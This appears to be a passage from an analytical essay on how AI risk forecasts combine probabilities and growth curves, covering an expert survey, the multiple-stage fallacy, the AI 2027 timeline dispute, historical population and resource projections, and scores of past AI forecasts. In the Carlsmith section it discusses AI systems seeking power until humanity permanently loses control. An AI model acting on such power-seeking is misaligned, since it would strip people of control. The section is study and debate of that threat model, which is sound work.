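A survey can cover many more risks than detailed models, which cover a few scenarios well but leave out most possible harms, though it covers each risk in much less depth. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 categories of AI risk over three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, they saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own answers. For each category in which they had expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

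Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to something like democracy or privacy on the scale of a civilisation. Experts made one set of estimates for a world that continues with business as usual and another for a world in which governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. These are the average chances of catastrophe for four of the highest-rated categories:

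| Category | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 categories had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, every category still had at least a 5% chance.

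These numbers are high, but the survey defines catastrophe much more broadly than warnings like Coxon's do. A million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population, and the financial condition requires no deaths. If losses are added up over the five years, the $67.9 billion a year in Anterola and colleagues' illustration would pass $100 billion within 18 months. A 21% chance of catastrophe in this survey is therefore compatible with a tiny chance of extinction.

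The experts may also be too pessimistic. People worried about AI may be more likely to join such a survey, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists rated extreme outcomes as much more likely than skilled forecasters did. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, though under a far stricter definition that included 800 million deaths. The experts disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level, and the intervals in the table show uncertainty about the panel's average, not the full spread of opinion.

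It is tempting to combine the categories into one overall chance. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

But the survey didn't ask for this probability, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring it because the outcomes are probably correlated. If a shared cause made all 18 catastrophes occur together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be only 10%.

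The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes weapons development, hacking and persuasion, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of some of the same abilities. If a criminal used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack could belong to both. If the developer had rushed the system's release to beat a rival, the attack could also count under competition. Adding the risks in each category would then count one disaster three times.

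The same overlap makes it impossible to extract separate estimates for biology, cyber and persuasion. Biology and cyber share the weapons category, and persuasion is spread across dangerous capabilities, disinformation and fraud. From the survey's figures, we can conclude only that the experts' estimate of the chance of at least one catastrophe should be no lower than 21.5%, their estimate for the highest single category. That leaves a range from 21.5% to near certainty, and a future survey would have to ask about the combined risk directly to narrow it.

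## How errors multiply and how the choice of factors changes the answer

A joint projection can use the right combination rule and still be far off, because small errors in the inputs, especially in growth rates, can become large errors in the result. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber capability fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The table shows how much growth each estimate implies.

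| Period | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8× | 5.9× | 2 |
| 3 years | 23× | 202× | 9 |
| 5 years | 181× | about 7,000× | 38 |

The ratio between the two forecasts grows exponentially, doubling about every 11 months. The choice of growth rate affects dates much less. The slower forecast takes 70% longer to reach any given level, so growth of 202 times takes 5.1 years instead of three. The same disagreement can therefore sound much larger when people argue about levels than when they argue about dates.

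An error in the danger level shifts the forecast date less when capability grows quickly. If the true danger level is ten times higher than a forecaster thought, capability needs another 3.3 doublings to reach it. That takes 16 months on a curve that doubles every 4.7 months, but 6.6 years on one that doubles every two years. If a threat needs every capability, the slow curves set the date, and they also have the worst data. Better data on hacking, which is a fast curve, would therefore barely improve the forecast for such a threat.

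### Errors in a product

Suppose a forecaster multiplies three factors and knows each only to within a factor of 3 either way. If all three estimates are too high or too low together, the product could be wrong by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors grow with the square root of the number of factors, so for n factors that are each uncertain by a factor of k:

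uncertainty of the product = k^√n if the errors are independent, or k^n if they move together

If three factors each have a threefold uncertainty and their errors are independent, the uncertainty in their product is 3^1.73, or about 6.7-fold. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 15-fold. When the factors all depend on how quickly the same AI models improve, their errors are probably closer to fully correlated than to independent.

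Whether the errors are independent also affects whether it helps to break a quantity into factors at all. Suppose the forecaster could have guessed the total directly to within a factor of 10. Splitting it into three factors reduces the error to a factor of 6.7 if the errors are independent, but increases it to a factor of 27 if they move together.

Rules that use only the smallest or largest estimate introduce a different problem by favoring errors in one direction. Suppose three capabilities are equal, and a forecaster estimates each to within a factor of 3, nine times out of ten. The smallest estimate will typically be about 40% too low, because it belongs to the capability the forecaster underestimated most. The largest will typically be about 75% too high. More data on each capability would shrink these errors, but adding capabilities to the list would increase them.

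### Single best guesses and the Drake equation

Multiplying one best guess per factor hides the uncertainty. The Drake equation, for example, estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy as a product of seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the share of habitable planets on which life begins. People who fill in one number for each factor often get a large answer, then wonder why nobody has found any sign of these civilisations, a puzzle called the Fermi paradox.

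Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single number for each uncertain factor. In their simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time.

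The average is 100 civilisations either way, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. But a minority of draws with very large numbers pull that average up, and the median is only about 9. For the real equation, where some factors are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, Sandberg and colleagues get an average of 27 million civilisations and a median of 0.32. They put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at about 52%, before accounting for our failure to detect any other civilisation.

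Multiplying best guesses can overstate the chance of a catastrophe, even when the product equals the average hazard. Suppose the best guesses multiply to a total hazard of 3 over a century, which implies a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe. If there is instead a 90% chance that the total is 0.1 and a 10% chance that it is about 29, the average is still 3, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 19%.

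Using a single guess for each factor can also make a danger look too small. People often give a middle value as their best guess, but the average is higher than the middle value when the plausible range extends further above it than below. Suppose three independent factors each have a 90% range from a third of the middle value to three times it. Their product is then, on average, about twice the product of the middle values. If each range instead runs from a tenth to ten times the middle value, the average is 19 times as large, so a forecaster who reports only the product of the middle values could understate the expected harm by that much without making a mistake about any single factor.

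### How many steps to count

Splitting a risk into steps can magnify small errors even when every factor is a probability. If a disaster needs ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance, the chance of all ten is 35%. At 95% each, it is 60%. Few people could say with confidence whether a step's chance is 90% or 95%, yet that difference multiplies the answer by about 1.7.

Dependence between the steps widens the range further. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on the reliability of multi-step problem-solving, proves that the limits given earlier for three conditions extend to any number of conditions. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed together between 50% and 95% of the time. If each succeeds 90% of the time, the range is 0% to 90%.

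Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks people should never estimate a probability by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

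Arbital grants that a low estimate of Trump's chance of winning the nomination may have been reasonable in August, but it was a mistake to assume that he would still face even odds at each remaining stage after winning four times against the odds. Forecasters should estimate the chance of each later stage by assuming that all the earlier ones have happened, and it is hard to change one's mind enough in response to purely imagined events. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. Some of the stages may also be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a contested convention.

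The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The paper considers AI systems that can make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking and persuasion. Carlsmith estimates the chance that each of six premises will be true by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

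| Premise | Chance |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
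| **All six** | **about 5%** |

Adding ten percentage points to each premise (five for the last, which can't exceed 100%) would raise the total to 13%. Subtracting ten from each would lower it to 1.6%. After the report came out in April 2021, Carlsmith's own estimate moved by about this much, to above 10% by May 2022.

Carlsmith also treats the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes this out for a similar argument:

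total chance = chance by the route described + chance by any other route

The other routes might include a gradual, permanent loss of human control without any single large disaster. A forecaster who leaves that term out has to argue that it is zero.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) that the multi-step format itself pushes the answer down. He argues that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two. Soares thinks that if the first surprising steps happen, some underlying force probably caused them and also makes the later steps much more likely.

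Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many things to be true. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. The skill is in working out how many separate conditions an argument has. He says an underlying force that connects several steps should be its own premise. He also doubts that everything in his argument is connected, since how hard it is to make AI safe has little to do with when powerful AI arrives.

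Neither Carlsmith nor Soares disputes the multiplication, and the number of steps seems to explain little of their disagreement. Using his own rough figures, Soares got 77% with three steps and 69% with six. Carlsmith's three-step version still gives about 5%, although this is a weak test because he deliberately kept his two versions consistent. The gap between 5% and 77% must come mostly from their different beliefs about the steps, even if Soares is right that the format encouraged Carlsmith to choose moderate numbers.

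Soares suggests checking an estimate by writing the opposite outcome as a chain too. For example, humanity might survive only if there are at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and researchers take safety seriously enough (60%). That gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that this works only if survival requires all three, and he thinks humanity might survive without one of them. If the two chains give very different probabilities of catastrophe, the choice of steps is influencing the result.

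### Too many routes to disaster

Listing many separate routes to disaster produces the opposite error. If each of ten independent routes has a 5% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 40%. With 20 routes, it is 64%. Soares notes that reasonable-sounding uncertainty pushes an "or" argument towards certainty just as it pushes an "and" argument towards zero. With six routes at 50% each, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 63 in 64.

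A person may be unwilling to assign less than 5% to any vivid scenario, even if 1% would be more accurate. With ten independent routes to catastrophe, that raises the estimated chance of at least one from under 10% to 40%. Splitting a route into parts can also raise the estimate, even though the actual risk is the same. Someone who gives "a major cyberattack" a 5% chance might also give 5% to attacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and water supplies when asked about each separately. If those four are independent, the chance of at least one is 19%.

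The remedy is to estimate the whole category first and then adjust the estimates for its parts to match. Overlap between the routes needs a separate correction, as it did in the survey of 272 experts. Arguments that treat biology, hacking and persuasion as separate routes are open to this error, while arguments that require all three are open to the multiple-stage error.

Neither kind of argument usually includes the chance that the whole analysis is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) examines this for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. If a safety argument might be flawed, then:

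chance of disaster = (chance the argument is sound × chance of disaster if it is) + (chance it is flawed × chance of disaster if it is)

Suppose a chain of steps puts the risk at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in 10,000, making the total about 100 times the calculated figure. According to the paper, experts had missed a significant flaw in the safety argument for an earlier accelerator. The correction matters most for very small estimates. An estimate of 20% could move in either direction if the argument behind it were wrong, but it would be unlikely to change a hundredfold.

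### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, started an unusually detailed dispute about the shape of growth curves. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, which the forecasters considered plausible, though it was not their median date. They supported the scenario with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of the best programmers at an AI company faster and more cheaply.

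In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long criticism of this model. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objects most strongly to a "superexponential" curve to which the forecasters gave a little under half the weight. On this curve, METR's time horizon first takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is therefore finite:

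4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

Because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years wherever it starts, even at a nanosecond. When a reader changed the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035. Replacing the 10% with 5% would double the wait to 90 months, but the original model used 10% in every simulation, with no allowance for error.

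The data were not enough to determine which curve was right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and both fit about equally well. On one, the time horizon became infinite by 2030, while on the other it was a few months in that year. titotal then drew six curves, each of which could be defended with a plausible story about which data points to ignore. Depending on the curve, a superhuman coder would arrive within a year, in about ten years, never, or at various dates in between.

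AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the criticism but accepts several points. The group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Fixing one bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. Together, the corrections from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few small ones from the group, moved the median in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

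The forecasters still defend the superexponential curve and say they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must eventually shoot upwards. They also expect skills to carry over between very long tasks, so that extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 is easier than extending it from one minute to two. These are reasons to expect the curve to bend at some point, but they don't establish whether it bends at a time horizon of a day or a century, and the forecast date depends on that.

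*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement between titotal and the forecasters to how closely a model has to match past data. titotal wants strong evidence for a model before anyone bases life decisions on it. The forecasters answer that people have to make such decisions anyway, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Both positions are reasonable, but they call for different ways of presenting the result. A single curve with a date looks like a finding, so a model meant as a guide to possible futures should come with several curves.

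AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group had previously forecast, moving the medians from 2027–2028 to about 2032. It allows for slower growth in computing power and other inputs, and lets users choose an ordinary exponential curve instead of the superexponential one. Most of the delay came from changes in how the group modelled AI's contribution to AI research, and less from new evidence about AI. The delay therefore shows more about how much the model's structure matters than about how fast AI was progressing.

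With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a median of late 2030. He then moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Mistakes can also make a forecast too late. AI Futures Project describes an error in an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Correcting it moves the predicted date from about 2040 to about 2030.

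### Flattening curves and slow adoption

Objections to joint projections concern different steps of the argument, so a good answer to one may be no answer to another.

| Objection | Step it concerns | If it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Several curves fit the data equally well | Trend | The date could be much earlier or much later |
| The curve will flatten | Trend | The danger comes later, or never if the limit is low enough |
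| Errors in the factors move together | Combination | The plausible range is much wider |
| The list of steps or routes is wrong | Combination | The probability could be too high or too low |
| Capability is not impact | Harm | AI could reach the predicted level on time without the predicted harm |

Growth will almost certainly flatten eventually, but early data don't show when. titotal demonstrated this with RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. An S-curve fitted to the scores implied that AI was already close to the maximum score, which titotal did not believe. The forecasters had chosen a maximum themselves rather than estimating it from the scores, and set it one-third above the best human score.

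Defenders of the trend reply that people have often predicted slowdowns that didn't happen. In the AI Futures Project's December post, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes the last ten years as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome". He still takes seriously possible limits on learning continuously after training and on learning from small amounts of data.

This record is good evidence against a stall in the next year or two, but weaker evidence that growth will continue for decades. If the chance of a stall were 50% every year, the probability of ten years without one would be 1 in 1,024. If the chance were 10% every year, that probability would be 35%. Ten years of growth therefore nearly rule out a 50% yearly chance, but a 10% chance remains quite plausible and would still give about even odds of a stall within seven years.

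Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took time to spread. They argue that in areas where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. People and organisations cause the delay, so faster growth in capability would not remove it.

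Kapoor and Narayanan restated this view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, so they accept much of the trend but dispute the step from capability to effects on society. Their one reservation about the trend is that AI has improved much faster on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. They give medicine as an example of a bottleneck, since AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years.

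That argument is strongest for harms that require institutions to adopt AI first, such as an accident after an electricity company lets AI run its grid. It is weaker for deliberate misuse, because criminals don't need regulators' approval. In the autumn of 2026, they were using AI attack tools within weeks. An attacker who wanted to make a biological weapon could also skip clinical trials, but would still face the difficulties of laboratory work.

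Slow adoption can also help attackers, since old software stays in use while the tools for attacking it improve. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right about both, slow adoption reduces the danger only to the extent that hospitals, power companies and governments use the extra time to prepare.

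## How earlier joint projections turned out

Some joint projections are old enough to compare with what happened. Three well-known ones, published between 1960 and 1972, combined population with technology, wealth or natural resources, and each pointed to disaster. AI forecasters have a shorter record, but researchers have scored it much more carefully. Most of the forecasters' misses were underestimates, unlike those of the earlier projections.

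### A population curve that became infinite in 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted this curve to them:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The term in brackets reaches zero on 13 November 2026, with a stated margin of 5.5 years either way, and the projected population becomes infinite. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not literally believe this and used the equation to draw attention to population growth.

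The formula contains only population, but the reasoning behind it couples population to technology. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, so their population growth slows. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population gets better at feeding and protecting itself. Slate Star Codex's *1960* describes a loop in which more people make more discoveries, which feed more people, who make more discoveries. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, show that a formula of this kind follows if the growth rate is proportional to the population, which is the squared rule from the mathematics of coupling. Fifty years before the date when the formula makes the population infinite, the population grows at about 2% a year. Ten years before that date, it grows at 10%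 a year, faster than people can reproduce.

The formula fit past population figures very well. According to the original paper, Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years. The formula also did well for decades after 1960. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by Willms, finds that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

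| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

When the day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

The formula's failure showed in the growth rate much earlier than in the total population. World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula's rate kept rising and overtook it in the 1970s. The population had started above the formula's curve, so the curve took about another 20 years to pass it. This helps to explain why writers disagree about when the formula failed. Slate Star Codex dates the failure to 1961, Zaccone and Trachenko put the change in growth around 1970, and *End of the world in 2026?*, which plots the totals, puts the failure around 2000.

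Population growth fell below the curve because people who could afford more children began to have fewer, a change called the demographic transition. Zaccone and Trachenko suggest that education may have contributed. Technology kept improving but no longer led to more births, which broke the feedback loop between population and technology. Slate Star Codex speculates that AI could restore the loop in another form, since money would buy more AIs to do research, and their discoveries would make more money.

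Zaccone and Trachenko's equation fits 12,000 years of data but can also produce alarming dates. In it, population becomes infinite as early as 2053 if growth returns to its pattern from before the 1970s, and halves by 2064 if a crisis suddenly limits the Earth to two billion people. Both results depend on assumptions about the future, which a good fit to past data can't test.

### Population × affluence × technology

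The biologist Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren developed a simpler combination in the early 1970s:

impact = population × affluence × technology

Affluence is output per person, and technology is environmental damage per unit of output. Multiplying both by the number of people always gives total damage, so the equation is true by definition. A forecast made with it can still be badly wrong, because someone has to predict each factor.

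Impact is the product of three factors, so their growth rates add. If population grows at 1% a year, affluence at 2% and damage per unit of output at 1%, impact grows at 4% and doubles in about 17 years. Cleaner technology makes the third rate negative. Only that rate changes in the next table.

| Yearly change in damage per unit | Yearly change in impact | Impact after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| +1% | +4% | 7.4× |
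| 0% | +3% | 4.5× |
| −3% | 0% | 1× |
| −5% | −2% | 0.37× |

Barry Commoner, another biologist, objected to the emphasis on population, pointing out that the American population grew by about 42% between 1946 and 1968 while many kinds of pollution grew several times over. He blamed new methods of production, such as detergents in place of soap and throwaway bottles in place of returnable ones. Ehrlich and Holdren replied that population multiplies the effect of everything else. A pollutant that grew tenfold over that period would have grown about sevenfold without population growth, if the other two factors had changed as they did. Both claims were therefore right, since technology could matter more than population while population growth still made the result worse.

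Later outcomes depended mostly on the technology term. American sulphur dioxide emissions fell by about 90% between 1990 and 2020, even though population grew by a third and output per person by nearly half. Emissions per unit of output therefore fell by about 95%, and a projection that held them constant would have overestimated 2020 emissions about 20-fold. Regulation caused much of the fall, and cheap natural gas helped by replacing coal. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, by contrast, rose by more than half between 1990 and 2019, because output grew faster than technology became cleaner.

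### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) projected trends that could affect each other. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including Donella and Dennis Meadows, made the projections with a computer model called World3. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, traces World3 to the work of Jay Forrester, who founded system dynamics. System dynamics models consist of stocks, such as people or factories, and flows that increase or reduce them. The computer calculates every flow from the current stocks, updates the stocks, and repeats.

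In World3, factories produce goods, and society reinvests part of the output in more factories, so industry grows exponentially. Factories also use up non-renewable resources. As the best deposits run out, extraction takes more machinery and leaves less output to reinvest. Once factories wear out faster than new investment replaces them, industry shrinks. Farms depend on industrial products, so food production falls too, and death rates rise. Pollution also harms food production and health, but only after a delay, so population and industry can grow beyond what the world can sustain before the damage appears.

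In the "standard run", which assumes no major change in behaviour, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to *Limits to Growth was right about collapse*. In a run with twice the resources, industry grows for longer and pollution causes the collapse instead.

Suppose the world has enough of a resource to last 250 years at today's rate of use. The growth rate of use matters far more than the size of the stock:

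| Yearly change in use | 250 years' supply lasts | 500 years' supply lasts |
|---|---|---|
| +4% | 60 years | 76 years |
| +2% | 90 years | 120 years |
| 0% | 250 years | 500 years |
| −1% | for ever | for ever |

In the last row, all future use equals only 100 years of use at today's rate. The MIT team could therefore argue that large new discoveries would barely delay a shortage, while their critics could argue that steady improvements in efficiency would prevent one.

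The economist William Nordhaus attacked this kind of modelling in a 1973 paper, "Measurement Without Data". Bardi, who defends *The Limits to Growth*, notes that Nordhaus aimed the paper at Forrester's earlier book but that the criticism broadly applied to the 1972 study too. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not taken a single relationship in the model from real data. The model also left out technological progress and the ability to replace scarce resources with other inputs, and in his view it got the link between income and population growth wrong. Simple changes to these assumptions gave a much more hopeful result. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had judged the population relationship in isolation, although other parts of the model modify it. In an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus says the MIT modellers' real contribution was to try to make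 explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression.

A group at the University of Sussex reran the models with steady progress in finding resources, recycling and controlling pollution. This postponed the collapse indefinitely. The MIT group doubted that technology could keep improving fast enough forever. The two groups therefore disagreed about a few growth rates that neither had measured well.

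Dennis Meadows and his co-authors have also said that they offered scenarios, not predictions. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom* quotes the environmental scientist Johan Rockström praising Meadows for always emphasising this. The defence is partly fair. If governments had responded to the warning and prevented the collapse, the standard run would not have been wrong. But a set of scenarios that fits every outcome can't count as a successful forecast, so it is more useful to compare the scenarios with each other.

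Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared the *Limits to Growth* scenarios with observed data. The two closest scenarios were the run with doubled resources and one with rapid technological progress. The standard run, which had fitted best in earlier comparisons, was no longer among them. Growth stops soon in both of the closest scenarios, but only the run with doubled resources ends in collapse. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst, though often not by much. The scenarios diverge significantly more after 2020, so most of the data came from a period when they were still fairly similar.

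*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted a later version of World3 to match the data more closely. The adjusted model still produced overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later. The largest adjustments were to the lifetime of factories, the delay before pollution does harm, and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry.

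These fits are weak evidence for a collapse. World3 produces decades of growth followed by a fall, and the data so far cover only the growth, which a simple trend line would also have predicted. The fall depends on how many resources remain and how pollution builds up. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, single out these quantities as hard to assess with the available data. World industrial output has not yet begun a sustained decline, but it could still peak a few years later than the model projected.

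### Forecasts of AI progress

The best-known joint projection of AI progress is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020. It multiplied growth in computing power by growth in algorithmic efficiency to estimate when the resulting effective compute would be enough to train an AI as capable as a person. Several of its estimates of the compute required came from biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. The projected date centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of the premises held up well but that the date no longer seems plausible. Accounting for AI's own contribution to research moved the median only from 2053 to 2043, which still looks late.

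Part of the error came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, an improvement of about 1.3-fold a year. Later estimates are threefold a year or more. If compute itself grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute rises a trillionfold in about 16 years at Cotra's rate and 11 years at the threefold rate.

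The Forecasting Research Institute has compared many AI forecasts with outcomes. In 2022 it asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) about long-term risks and shorter-term developments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their answers to the first 38 questions. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

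| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results in the table share a cause, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would give all four together a chance of about 3 in 100,000. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Only the experts had improved by the second year.

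Forecasters sometimes overestimate technological progress too. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple algorithm that continued the current trend, which is some evidence for relying on plain extrapolation over short periods.

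The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced with 339 experts. AI systems have already reached or come close to several of the panel's forecasts, well before the dates given. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

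The largest misses were in mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), another survey of the panel, experts gave a 10% chance that by 2027 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for a result of this kind was about 2054. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

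People who already expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 participants in a one-year survey, half of whom expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but too low on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where they expected a top score of 62% and the actual top score was 82%. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to high, which it did. Nobody could score their forecast for persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category.

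Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) find that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. They revised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Their scenario was still closer to what happened than forecasts that put the same developments decades away.

Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on a virology test, then overestimated how well novices would do with AI's help in a laboratory trial. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the 46 experts and 22 top forecasters predicted that AI would not match a leading team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and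 Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in Active Site's trial, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%.

The experts in the first of these studies put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI then matched them, but the later survey did not show this fivefold increase. Its median estimate was 0.3% before participants saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. The two surveys did, however, have different participants and slightly different definitions.

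### Feedback, substitution and the length of a forecast

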